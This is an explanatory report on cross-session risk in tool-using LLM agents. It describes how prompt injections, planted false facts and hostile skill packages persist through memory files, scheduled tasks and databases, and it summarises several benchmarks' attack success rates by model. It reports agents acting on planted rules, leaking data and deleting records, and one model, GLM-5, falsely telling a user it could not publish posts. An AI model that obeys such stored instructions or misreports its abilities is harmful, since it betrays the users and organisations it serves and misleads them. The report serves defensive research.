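# Provenance gaps in tool-using LLM agents: how files, logs and memory carry risk from one session to the next

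## What an agent leaves behind when a session ends

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM working in a loop. It reads the material it has, requests an action such as opening a file or sending an email, receives the result as text, and repeats this until it has an answer. Agents also write files, notes, database rows and memory entries, many of which outlast the session. Later runs and other agents read them, often with nothing to show whether the content came from the user, the company's own records or a stranger's web page.

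A provenance gap exists when an agent, or a defence meant to check the agent, uses a stored item and no available record shows where that item came from. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* and outlined a remedy, lineage tagging, in which each stored item is tagged with its sources and anything derived from it inherits the tag. Without such a record, a note that looked harmless when the agent wrote it can later lead the agent to misdirect a payment or leak a secret, when the page that would have explained the note is no longer in view.

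### The loop and the context window

On its own, a model can only answer with text. To let it act, developers give it tools, which are software functions the model can request by name with arguments it chooses. Each output is then either a plain-language reply or a tool request. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the surrounding application still decides whether to run the call, and most defences in this field depend on that.

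Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the cycle for developers who build on its agent software. The program sends the model the user's prompt, standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. If the response requests tools, the program runs them, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until a response contains no tool request. In Anthropic's example, fixing failing software tests takes four turns. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth.

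All the information the model has about this work is in its context window, the text it receives at each turn. The window fills as the agent works because every file it opens and every tool result stays there. When the window nears its limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction.

A session is one run of an agent with its own conversation history. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, and several instances can share a folder of files without sharing a conversation. When a session ends, its history normally drops out of use and the next session starts with a fresh context window. But a user can resume an old session, and Anthropic's software then restores the whole context, including the files the agent read and the actions it took. An agent can also lose track of where information came from well before a session ends. Compaction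 may keep a claim and drop the page it came from, and a subagent (a helper instance that takes on part of a task) returns only its final response to the main agent, without the material it read.

### What stays

Safety is easier to reason about when an agent resets after each task. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that if the past disappears, a designer need only check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Those checks are no longer enough once an agent keeps anything. A stored preference can silently fill in the arguments of a tool call, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher.

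A persistent artifact is anything an agent writes that outlasts the session, whether a file, a log, a database row, a memory entry or a scheduled task. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation, shows how little a memory entry needs to contain. To save one, the model sends a request with a path and a block of text, and the developer's application writes that text to storage the developer controls. To read it back, the model asks to view the path and gets the text with line numbers. Neither request has a field for the text's source. Developers could add one, since their own code does the writing, but the specification does not call for it. Whenever the tool is on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction for the model to look through its memory directory before doing anything else.

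Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, records slightly more. According to Anthropic's documentation, it keeps its notes as plain text files and marks each with a type (user, feedback, project or reference) and the time of the last write. All working copies of a code repository on one machine share a memory folder, so a note from one instance reaches the others. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a retention period but exempts the memory files. If a transcript was the only record linking a note to a particular document, the note remains after that record is deleted.

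When stored text returns in a later session, it can appear more authoritative than it did originally. Claude Code, for example, has a separate file of project instructions, which it delivers to the model as a user message. A user can ask the agent to add text to that file, so a sentence that first reached the model as tool output, such as the contents of a web page, can return in a user message in every later session.

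### Why the origin of text matters to a model

What an agent leaves behind matters more because models can't reliably tell instructions from information. Before each call, the loop turns the whole conversation, including user requests, tool results and any memory entries, into a single string of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model doesn't distinguish data from instructions within that string and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in a document, web page or email so that a model that was supposed to process the content treats the text as a command. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the screening model approves it. Databases once had a similar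 weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately, but David C thinks prompt injection may never get an equivalent fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, adds that persistent attackers have kept getting past explicit markers between instructions and data.

### Provenance, trust and secrecy

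Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and who or what produced it. Lineage is the part of provenance that lists the earlier items the content was made from, such as the two documents an agent used to write a summary. A trust label, such as "trusted" or "external", indicates how far an agent may rely on the content to justify an action. Somebody decides on the label based on the facts in the provenance record, so two companies with identical records of the same document could reasonably label it differently.

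None of the three establishes that the content is true. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for governing shared agent memory, gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that stays fully traceable after the customer has cancelled the booking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also warns against treating a verified origin as proof of safety. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the evidence that supports a decision from the events that influenced it, since a false memory entry can cause an action without being valid evidence for it.

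Trust labels come in two kinds, and confusing them leads to bad rules. An integrity label specifies whether content may justify an action, and a confidentiality label specifies who may see it. A public web page contains no secrets, but it should have little influence on decisions about a company's money. A payroll file from the company's own system may be entirely reliable and still be unfit for an outside email.

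In the scheme of Costa and colleagues, every piece of data carries a label of each kind, and a text that draws on several pieces takes the more restrictive value on both scales. One untrusted paragraph therefore makes the whole summary untrusted. The same logic applies if the labels are lists of names instead of two-valued scales. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them, so permitted readers combine by intersection. If the same lists show who could have written each document, any of the four could have shaped the combined text, and one has to trust them all. Possible writers therefore combine by union.

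The labels are checked at a sensitive action, meaning a tool call with consequences outside the conversation, such as sending mail, paying, running code or publishing. Costa and colleagues' integrity rule allows such a call only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. Their confidentiality rule allows information to be sent through a channel only if everyone on that channel may read it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) points out that evidence can be directly relevant to a decision and still lack the authority to determine it.

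### The vendor's document

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks an agent to read a document from an outside vendor and save whatever will be useful later. The delivery terms include a bank account for paying the vendor, and the next sentence limits that account to orders from one regional office. Before session 1 ends, the agent writes a short summary to memory, including a line that payments to this vendor go to that account.

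Three weeks later the clerk opens session 2 and asks the agent to settle the vendor's latest invoice. The agent looks through its memory, finds the summary, and prepares a payment to the account, or an email asking the finance department to make one. Nobody mentions the document and the agent does not reopen it. If the memory works like Claude Code's notes, the two sessions compare like this:

| | In view during session 1 | In view during session 2 |
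|---|---|---|
| The claim about the account | The vendor's wording, in a tool result | The agent's wording, in a memory file |
| Who made the claim | The vendor, in a document the agent had just opened | Nothing |
| The limit to one regional office | The following sentence | Nothing |
| Whether the clerk confirmed the account | The clerk's messages, which never mention it | Nothing either way |
| Date | The date on the document | The time of the last write to the note |

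The provenance gap lies in those missing entries. A filter that inspects only session 2 is no better placed than the agent: it has an ordinary request from an employee, a tidy note from the company's own memory folder, and a payment that fits both. (*TRACER* (2026) uses "provenance gap" for something narrower, the missing links between the claims in an agent's answer and the tool results behind them.)

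This can go wrong even if the vendor is honest, the account number is correct, and the document contains no hidden instruction. The summary no longer records that an outsider supplied the number, which a careful finance department would want to know before moving money. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss "authority collapse", meaning that a claim is kept without the limits on its use.

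One benchmark tests whether the memories that models write overstate the authority behind a claim. It uses 350 pairs of conversation histories based on customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but the user states the claim in one, while in the other it comes only from a source without the authority to settle the matter, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least some unauthorised claims became memories that implied more authority than their source had.

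On average, the models kept 17.8% of the unauthorised claims but dropped the limits on their use. That rate is low mostly because the models left out 74.0% of the claims. Roughly two thirds of the claims they kept lost their limits. An agent whose job is to remember vendor details can't rely on such omissions for safety.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the step that corresponds to session 2. They gave the models a memory with its source removed and a task that depended on that memory. The models carried out the action in 50.3% of the cases where the source had not authorised it and in 49.4% of the cases where the user had. The test almost guarantees similar rates because the two memories make the same claim. The same is true of the clerk's agent, since a better model reading the same bare line would have no more information. Keeping the source in the wording of the memory helped somewhat,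 but the models still took the unauthorised action 40.5% of the time.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a fuller memory entry, with a record that traces back to the user's original request, the planning step, the tool call that produced the content and the permission under which the agent saved it. The entry also has a trust label and an expiry date. In the vendor case, such an entry would show in session 2 that the account number came from a tool call that read an outsider's document, and that the clerk had asked only for a summary, not for a change of payment details.

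Ordinary file records are too coarse to show where a note's content came from. *LMLineage* (2026) observes that classical data lineage tracks files and tables, whereas with an agent we usually need to know which input sentence led to which output sentence. A file log for the clerk's memory folder would correctly show that the agent wrote the note three weeks ago, but the entry would be the same if the clerk had dictated the account number.

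## How a harmless-looking artifact does harm later

In the vendor case, an agent wrote down an outsider's claim and a later session relied on it as fact. A later session may also take a request in stored text for an order, or use stored data for a purpose nobody approved. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested these three mechanisms with a benchmark called SkillRelayBench. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) measured harm that arises only when an agent combines pieces that are each acceptable on their own.

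For each mechanism, a defender needs to know what a check could have caught when the agent wrote the item, because that may be the only check. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), current defences typically inspect entries when the agent writes them and do not reassess them later. A check also has the most information available at that point, since the source is usually still in the agent's context window.

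### A request becomes an order

Suppose a supplier's delivery guide asks customers to copy the supplier's freight partner into every order confirmation. An agent that summarises the guide adds this to its notes as something to do next time. A month later an employee asks the agent to send a confirmation, and it copies in the freight partner. The employee could have ignored the supplier's request in the guide, but in the agent's notes it looks like part of their own company's procedure.

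A check when the agent wrote the note could have caught much of the problem, because the note contained an instruction for future sessions, the employee had asked only for a summary, and the guide was still in the agent's context. A check that reads only the note has much less evidence, since agents routinely leave each other legitimate instructions. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran four publicly available prompt-injection filters on the sessions in which an attacker's content first reached an agent. The filters flagged between 0% and 14.8% of cases. No check at that stage could determine whether the employee who sends next month's confirmation will want the freight company to see it.

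Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured in *MemHarmBench* how often an outsider's rule changes an agent's later decision. They put a rule for future work into one outside document, had an agent process it, then removed the document and opened a new session with an ordinary task. When the agent had saved the rule, its later decision matched the attacker's choice 59.4% to 76.4% of the time, depending on the model and agent software. On average, in 55.7% of these runs the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no visible irregularity, such as looping or self-contradiction.

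The agents saved the rule in 75% to 92% of attempts, but the first task included an explicit request to adopt a workflow convention, and an agent that hadn't saved the rule got one follow-up prompt. The results are therefore better evidence of what a stored rule does than of how often agents would save one without that encouragement.

Stating next to a rule which records it covered gave only partial protection. In a separate test with Claude Code, Wang, Feng and colleagues changed the field that specified this scope so that it conflicted with the record in the later task. The agents saved the mismatched rule less often, but when they did save it, they still followed it in 62.5% of cases with one model and 66.7% with the other.

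### A false statement becomes evidence

In an example from Liao and colleagues, a support team's records list a software fault as open and mention a workaround. An agent summarizes the records in notes that mark the fault as resolved. In a later session, an agent uses the notes to write a help page that tells customers the fault is fixed. An attacker causes the error here, but a careless summary would have the same effect.

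A filter that looks for instructions would miss the error because the notes contain no instructions. Comparing the notes with the records, which were available at the time, could have caught it. This comparison is impossible when the false statement comes from outside and the company has no record of its own to check it against, as with a new vendor's bank details.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) reports that a filter that sees only the text caught 83.2% of the hidden instructions in a standard test set but refused none of 360 plainly worded false statements, such as a wrong count of a user's playlists. The filter belongs to a memory product that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Much of its success with the instructions depended on their form. The stage that looks for passwords and other secrets caught 62% of the instructions by itself, because many contained strings that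 resembled credentials.

The false statements made up about 1.2% of the stored memories, yet they cut the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter would not help much, because it would need the correct playlist count to recognise a wrong one, and if that count were available, the agent wouldn't need the memory.

False statements were also the most effective content in tests by Xie, Zhu and colleagues, which covered 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. The attacker controlled only the first session, and the second began with a clean request from the user. Across five models, attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Their explanation is that a model only has to accept a fact as background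 knowledge, while a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses.

Models sometimes correct a false fact that conflicts with what they learned in training. An earlier version of *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* presented this as a general result, but Wang (2026) withdrew that claim because two models corrected the false facts and two others kept them. This kind of self-correction would not help the support team anyway, because a model could not learn from its training whether that particular fault was still open.

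### Data outlives its permission

An office manager asks an agent to collect employees' home addresses so that the company can ship them new laptops. The agent saves the addresses in a staff spreadsheet. Two months later a colleague asks for a list of employees for a conference organiser, and the agent attaches the spreadsheet. All the addresses are correct, but the company had permission only to collect them, not to give them to a conference organiser.

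A check when the file was written would have found a legitimate spreadsheet. It could have recorded that the file held personal data and that the manager wanted the addresses for shipping, but not who would ask for the file later. If nobody records the purpose when the file is written, a later check may be unable to reconstruct it from the wording alone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about lost origins.

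Liao and colleagues use a version in which, unlike in the home addresses example, the import itself goes beyond the user's request. A user authorises an agent to import records from a public folder, but a modified script also reads the private folder next to it and puts everything in one database. In a later session, the agent gives the database to a contractor. Although the disclosure happens only then, comparing the request with the folders the script opened would have revealed the unauthorised import.

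### Acceptable pieces, harmful together

Suppose an agent preparing a report on storage costs saves a list of folders that nobody has opened for a year. Some weeks later another employee asks an agent to free up disk space. That agent finds the list and deletes the folders, including tax records that the company has to keep. The list was accurate, the request was reasonable, and the employee was entitled to delete files.

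A check run when the agent saved the list could have confirmed that it contained no secrets, instructions or errors. It could not have found the harm, which depended on a later request. A broader check could compare each new item with everything already in the workspace, but it would still miss combinations with files and tools added later. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* attributes the success of such compound threats to each step looking legitimate on its own.

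Xie, Du and colleagues tested combinations of skills, which are packages of instructions, code and reference files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In 150 cases, they paired a read-only skill that finds a target, such as a device, with a skill that can act on it. They counted a run with both skills as harmful only if the agent acted on the target that the read-only skill had found. No runs were harmful with the read-only skill alone, and 1.4% were harmful with the other skill alone. When both skills were available and the task was neutrally worded, an average of 33.6% of runs were harmful across nine models.

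Harm rates varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of the combined runs, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.3%. Claude's rate was no higher than with the acting skill alone.

Another part of the benchmark tested whether a favourable review makes a later request seem safer. Five models were asked to install a harmful skill, and they complied in 1.1% of cases without a review and in 83.9% after a separate review skill had given its endorsement. With the endorsement, four models exceeded 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 25.2%. All these tests took place within one shared context, so they are evidence that combinations can be harmful, but not that the pieces remain dangerous after the conversation ends.

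### Two sessions and a shared workspace

SkillRelayBench, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, has 30 scenarios from ten business domains. Each scenario consists of two related tasks, and the benchmark resets the conversation between them. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of customer support records and then, in a new session, asks the agent to submit the summary to a support portal. The benchmark covers requests, false statements and misused data, but not combinations of individually acceptable pieces.

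The researchers started with skill packages that did these jobs properly, and ran them to confirm that the agent used the intended skills and passed its work from one session to the next through a saved artifact. They then made hostile versions. For each scenario and each of the three mechanisms, they put the hostile content in the first package's instructions, code or bundled reference material, which gave 270 cases. They also changed the second package to steer the agent towards using what the first had left behind. The users' requests and the original business records stayed the same.

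Between sessions, the test software kept the workspace and cleared the conversation. The second session started in a new container (an isolated software environment) with a new home directory, so the agent had the saved files and databases but no memory of where they came from. Simulated services recorded what they received, and the agent could not access those records. Seven model configurations each attempted all 270 cases once, for 1,890 runs in total.

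Two separate AI judges, both running on GPT-5.4, then examined the logs, files and service records. One decided whether the agent had carried out both of the user's tasks. The other decided whether the harm had occurred, and whether it had occurred in the intended way. These are the results by model:

| Model | Agent software | Harm occurred | Harm through the intended chain | Both user tasks completed |
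|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 77.4% | 61.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 70.4% | 56.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 68.1% | 41.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Gemini CLI | 75.9% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Gemini CLI | 59.3% | 53.3% | 79.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 46.7% | 35.6% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 55.2% | 42.6% | 77.4% |
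| All runs | | 64.7% | 50.2% | 76.3% |

In 1,001 runs, or 53.0%, the agent completed the user's work and also caused the harm. An employee who checked only whether the summary had reached the portal would have been satisfied. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of harm but also completed the fewest tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to failure to finish the work.

### Attack success and chain success

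The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the harmful result occurs, so saving hostile content or attempting an action that fails does not count. But the rate includes harm that had little to do with a stored artifact. For example, an agent might send out the confidential data in the first session, or the second package might lead it to cause the harm even without the saved file.

The chain success rate excludes those cases. It counts a run only if the run uses the two packages in their intended roles in separate sessions, the later session uses an artifact from the earlier one to produce the harm, and the first session has not already completed the violation. This rate is the more informative one for a defender interested in artifacts. Of the 1,223 successful attacks, 948 (about 78%) met the conditions.

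The choice of rate also changes which model looks safer. GPT-5.4-mini looks more vulnerable than Gemini-3.7-Flash on overall attack success (68.1% against 59.3%) but less vulnerable on chain success (41.5% against 53.3%). A company comparing how safely the two models handle saved files could draw the wrong conclusion from the overall figures.

The same is true of the mechanisms. Their overall success rates are fairly close, but the chain rates are much further apart:

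| Mechanism | Harm occurred | Harm through the intended chain |
|---|---|---|
| False statement taken as evidence | 68.3% | 61.0% |
| Request taken as an order | 66.3% | 49.5% |
| Data used beyond its scope | 59.5% | 40.0% |

False evidence had the highest chain rate, or tied for it, in six of the seven configurations. Liao and colleagues suggest this is because no agent has to accept an explicit request for a malicious operation. The later agent only has to treat its notes as true. Xie, Zhu and colleagues also found false facts to be the most effective in their tests, which strengthens the result because they used a different kind of attacker and mostly different models.

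Hostile code in the first package produced a chain rate of 59.0%, compared with 47.0% for reference material and 44.4% for written instructions. A script can change a file as part of normal data processing, so the agent never has to agree to anything suspicious. The next session may then have the altered file but not the code that altered it.

Chains succeeded in all ten artifact formats, at rates between 36.5% and 69.8%, so a defence that watches only written notes is not enough. The three most common formats were SQLite databases (48.3%), JSON data files (54.0%) and Excel spreadsheets (44.0%). These rates can't be used to rank the formats, because each format appeared in different scenarios with different skills.

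### An attacker at both ends

The attacker in SkillRelayBench controls two packages, which most outsiders could not do. The first makes the agent save something harmful, and the second encourages a later session to use it. In the vendor case, the vendor controls one document and has no influence over the skill the clerk's agent uses to make payments. The benchmark's figures therefore apply to a company that has installed two cooperating hostile packages, not to an ordinary workplace. The agents also ran without anyone approving their tool calls, whereas some workplaces would require approval.

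Liao and colleagues modified both packages in every hostile case, so their results can't show how often the first package would succeed with an unmodified second one, which would be a more useful number for most companies. The chain rate establishes that the artifact was part of the route to the harm, but it doesn't separate the artifact's influence from the second package's.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a weaker attacker than SkillRelayBench does. An outsider plants one item in something the agent reads, such as an email, and then has no further access. An attack counts as successful if the harm occurs in at least one of five later sessions. Both benchmarks tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which allows a rough comparison. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, GPT-5.4 caused harm in 3.3% of cases when the planted item became a scheduled task and in 8.3%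 when it entered memory. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 10.0% and 22.2%. In SkillRelayBench, the chain rates were 56.3% for GPT-5.4 and 42.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The second hostile package probably accounts for part of that gap, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks and agent software, and some of the lower figures come from very few successes (3.3% is one case in 30). Outsiders were more successful against another model that Xu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B, which caused harm in 52.8% of the memory cases.

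SkillRelayBench's AI judges may misread borderline cases, and GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the models tested. Each configuration attempted each case only once, and agents can behave differently on a second attempt, so small differences between models mean little.

The seven models are also no longer the newest from their companies. Liao and colleagues reran three of them with SkillRelayGuard, a defence they built, but no rerun of the benchmark on newer models appears to have been published. The closest evidence is a small test in *MemHarmBench* with the more recent Claude Haiku 5.5. It used web pages on which a seller had used text or an image to ask the agent to remember to favour a particular product. The model chose that product in 42.5% of later sessions after a single exposure to the text, 40.0% after a single exposure to the image, and 2.5% with a clean image.

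## Why checking one conversation at a time misses the problem

In the vendor case, a better filter for session 2 wouldn't help, because nothing in that session shows where the agent's note came from. The same limit applies to any person or system, however careful, that judges from that transcript alone. Their minimum error rate can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Two histories, one transcript

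Suppose the note about the bank account could have come about in two ways. In the clean history, the clerk checked the account number with the vendor by phone and told the agent to remember it. In the bad history, the agent took the number from the vendor's document and left out the limit to one regional office. Either way, the agent saved the same line in the same file. The argument has four steps:

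1. The conversation from session 1 is gone, so only the file links the two sessions.
2. The file is the same in both histories, and so are the clerk's new request and the agent's standing instructions. The model therefore receives exactly the same text.
3. The same text leads to the same behaviour. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs can differ, but the history has no effect on how they differ.
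4. A detector that reads only the session 2 transcript therefore has to treat the two histories alike. If its verdict is partly random, the chance of a warning is the same for both.

Xu and colleagues also write that, in their own tests, the record of an agent that reads a planted note and acts on it is byte-identical to that of an agent using a legitimate note.

A detector could ignore the wording and look at the order of events, such as a memory read followed by an outgoing email. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) finds that legitimate actions based on memory produce the same pattern. A log of operations also can't show which memory read returned the harmful text, or whether the email used it.

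A detector can overcome this limit only with more information. It could use a record of where the note came from, or also read other sessions, as the monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) does.

### The lowest possible error rate

Among the session 2 transcripts that look exactly like the clerk's, let p be the share with a bad history. A detector's error rate on these transcripts is p if it passes them all and 1 − p if it flags them all. If it flags a share q at random, its error rate is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which lies between those two values. So no detector can have an error rate on these transcripts below the smaller of p and 1 − p.

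With p = 2%, 10,000 such transcripts include 200 with a bad history:

| What the detector does | Bad histories missed | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags none | 200 | 0 | 2% |
| Flags half at random | 100 | 4,900 | 50% |
| Flags all | 0 | 9,800 | 98% |

A detector that never flags anything has the lowest error rate here, with 98% accuracy. A better test is whether a detector flags bad transcripts more often than clean ones, and in this case it can't at any threshold.

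A missed payment fraud and a needless warning also count equally in the error rate. Flagging nothing misses 200 frauds, while flagging everything raises 9,800 false alarms, so flagging everything is cheaper if a miss costs more than 49 times as much as a false alarm. In that case, it may be sensible for a company to have someone confirm every payment that relies on a stored account number, but that person needs something besides the transcript, such as the vendor's phone number.

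Real transcripts vary, so the limit applies separately to each group of identical transcripts. The average across the groups is the lowest error rate any detector could reach, called the Bayes error rate.

Two papers reach related conclusions with formal models. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) considers filters that apply fixed rules to a stored entry's content alone to decide whether it should reach the model. Sharma argues that an attacker with unlimited attempts can always write an entry that passes, so no such filter can guarantee a limit on harm in the worst case. The theorem makes sense only for filters that let ordinary entries through, because a filter that blocks everything stops harmful entries but makes the stored entries useless.

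Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, used software to check every state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. When permission to act depended on content, the software found a three-step failure in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase. Failures were also possible whenever the system did not fix an entry's origin when storing it. These results apply to the small model and do not measure how often real agents fail.

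### When the content gives itself away

The argument applies only when both histories leave the same file, and often they don't. Few legitimate notes contain an instruction to copy all outgoing mail to an unknown address, so a detector can flag such notes with few false alarms. If 80 of the 200 bad transcripts contained something that no clean transcript did, the minimum number of errors would fall from 200 to 120.

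Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested a document of this kind, which presented forwarding mail as a compliance rule. A classifier built from 60 examples and two small language models failed to flag it, but three of the most capable models recognised it. Filters on the user's messages could not catch it, because the document reached the agent through a search.

Injected instructions are much harder to catch when they sound harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors on such instructions hidden in ordinary documents. The detectors gave scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003, where a score near 1 means an almost certain attack. One detector's score fell when the instructions were placed in the document, but rose when they were placed in meaningless filler of the same length.

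Xie, Zhu and colleagues ran the four filters on both first and later sessions. In the later sessions, the filters flagged between 0.4% and 36.2% of attacks. Even the highest figure means little without the false-alarm rate, since a filter that flagged 36.2% of all sessions at random would match it. Erratic behaviour is also an unreliable sign. In the MemHarmBench tests, Wang, Feng and colleagues found looping, self-contradiction or similar anomalies in only 3.3% to 8.1% of later sessions in which an agent had a stored rule from an outside document.

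Checking the recipient can help when the wording looks innocent. In CarryoverBench, Xu and colleagues' benchmark of attacks by an outsider who plants one item and then leaves, GLM-5 acted on fewer than half of the planted notes in its memory. They found that it never treated the notes themselves as suspect, but skipped messages to addresses that didn't look internal unless the user confirmed them.

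This caution could also keep GLM-5 from doing what the user asked. In one case the user asked it to publish some social media posts, and a planted note contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. GLM-5 sent nothing and told the user it had no ability to publish posts, although it had published some in the previous session. It never mentioned the address, so the claim that it checked the recipient is the researchers' interpretation of the logs.

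The check also depended on having a user to ask. When a timer started GLM-5 with no user present, it carried out 11 of 12 planted tasks at the first opportunity. In the vendor case, checking whether the recipient is familiar would help little, because any new vendor's bank account is unfamiliar.

### Planting and triggering

CarryoverBench has 101 attack tasks in 12 personal-assistant settings, such as shopping, banking and email. The outsider's instruction can work through three channels:

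- In 35 tasks, the instruction calls for immediate harm.
- In 30, it asks the agent to add a recurring job to a task file. The agent software wakes the agent at intervals to carry out whatever the file lists.
- In 36, it asks for a memory entry, which can cause harm when the user later makes a related request.

Xu and colleagues tested five models with Nanobot, an open-source agent program. A rule-based checker searched the agent's tool calls for the attacker's address or other markers. The checker may miss an attack if the agent rewrites an address in an unexpected form, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

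For the scheduled and memory channels, the benchmark measures two stages separately. Planting means that the agent saves the instruction, and triggering means that the saved instruction causes harm in a later session. The attack success rate (ASR) is the product of the two rates:

ASR = Pr(plant) × Pr(trigger given plant)

Qwen3-235B, for example, saved the instruction in 24 of the 36 memory tasks (66.7%). Of those 24 saved instructions, 19 (79.2%) caused harm in at least one of five later sessions. The attack success rate was therefore 19 out of 36, or 52.8%.

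Models with similar success rates can have different weaknesses. In the memory channel, the rate was 11.1% for GLM-5 and 8.3% for GPT-5.4. GLM-5 saved nine instructions and acted on four, while GPT-5.4 saved only three but acted on all of them. GPT-5.4's protection came almost entirely from the first session, when the source was still visible.

For example, one email asked the agent to restore a recurring status report that included an outside link. GLM-5 added the job to its task file, while GPT-5.4 left it out and told the user that it would not set up an automated job based on an email alone. An agent that later found the job in its own task file would not have seen the email, so it would not have had that reason to be suspicious.

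Some of the trigger rates are based on very few cases. GPT-5.4 saved only one of the 30 scheduled tasks, so its 100% trigger rate there comes from one case. Its 100% rate in the memory channel comes from three cases. Even if those three are independent, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%. The evidence that triggering offers little protection is much stronger for Qwen3-235B, which saved 28 scheduled tasks and carried out 25 of them at least once.

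A refusal in one session can also be misleading. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that models may refuse to carry out a malicious instruction but still leave it in memory, where it can reach a later session or a weaker model. A reviewer who saw only the first conversation might count the attack as a failure.

Leong found a similar problem with the later request. Three models never leaked a document in 40 runs each when that request asked only for a draft email. When it supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, the models leaked in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs. They had leaked nothing in the earlier runs mostly because they had hardly sent any email.

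### Five later sessions

To see whether planted instructions faded, Xu and colleagues ran five follow-up sessions for each scheduled or memory attack. Each session had a fresh conversation but the same files. These are the numbers of attacks, converted from their percentages:

| Model | Scheduled tasks saved (of 30) | Harm in session 1 | Harm in session 5 | Memory entries saved (of 36) | Harm in session 1 | Harm in session 5 |
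|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

The scheduled figures for three models fell slightly, but there was no steady decline across both channels. Xu and colleagues explain that the planted text stays in a file, so clearing the conversation doesn't remove it.

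The design made stable results likely. In the memory channel, every follow-up session used the same request and the researchers set the models to minimise random variation, so five sessions are closer to one test repeated five times than to a week of ordinary use. Nanobot also adds an instruction to apply saved preferences automatically, without confirmation, which probably raises the trigger rates.

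A separate experiment varied the follow-up request for GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B. Between 54% and 83% of the planted memories caused harm when the user repeated or rephrased the original request, but none of the 34 planted memories did when the user asked for something different, even in the same subject area. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their memory trigger rates as an upper bound. The vendor case is close to that bound because the clerk asks to pay an invoice, which is what the note about the account is for.

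Whether a planted entry has any effect also depends on how the agent loads its memory. Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured loading as a third stage, between saving and acting. The planted text reached the model every time when the software always loaded the stored file, but only about half the time when the agent had to search for it.

Other experiments find that the attacker's influence fades somewhat over time. Wang, Feng and colleagues put up to four unrelated work sessions between the attack and the test. Among agents that had saved the attacker's rule, the share that followed it fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested agents with five memory systems on sequences of up to 60 tasks. The attacker's influence declined in four of the systems but held steady at about 15% of later tasks in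 the fifth, Letta, which always keeps part of its memory in the model's context.

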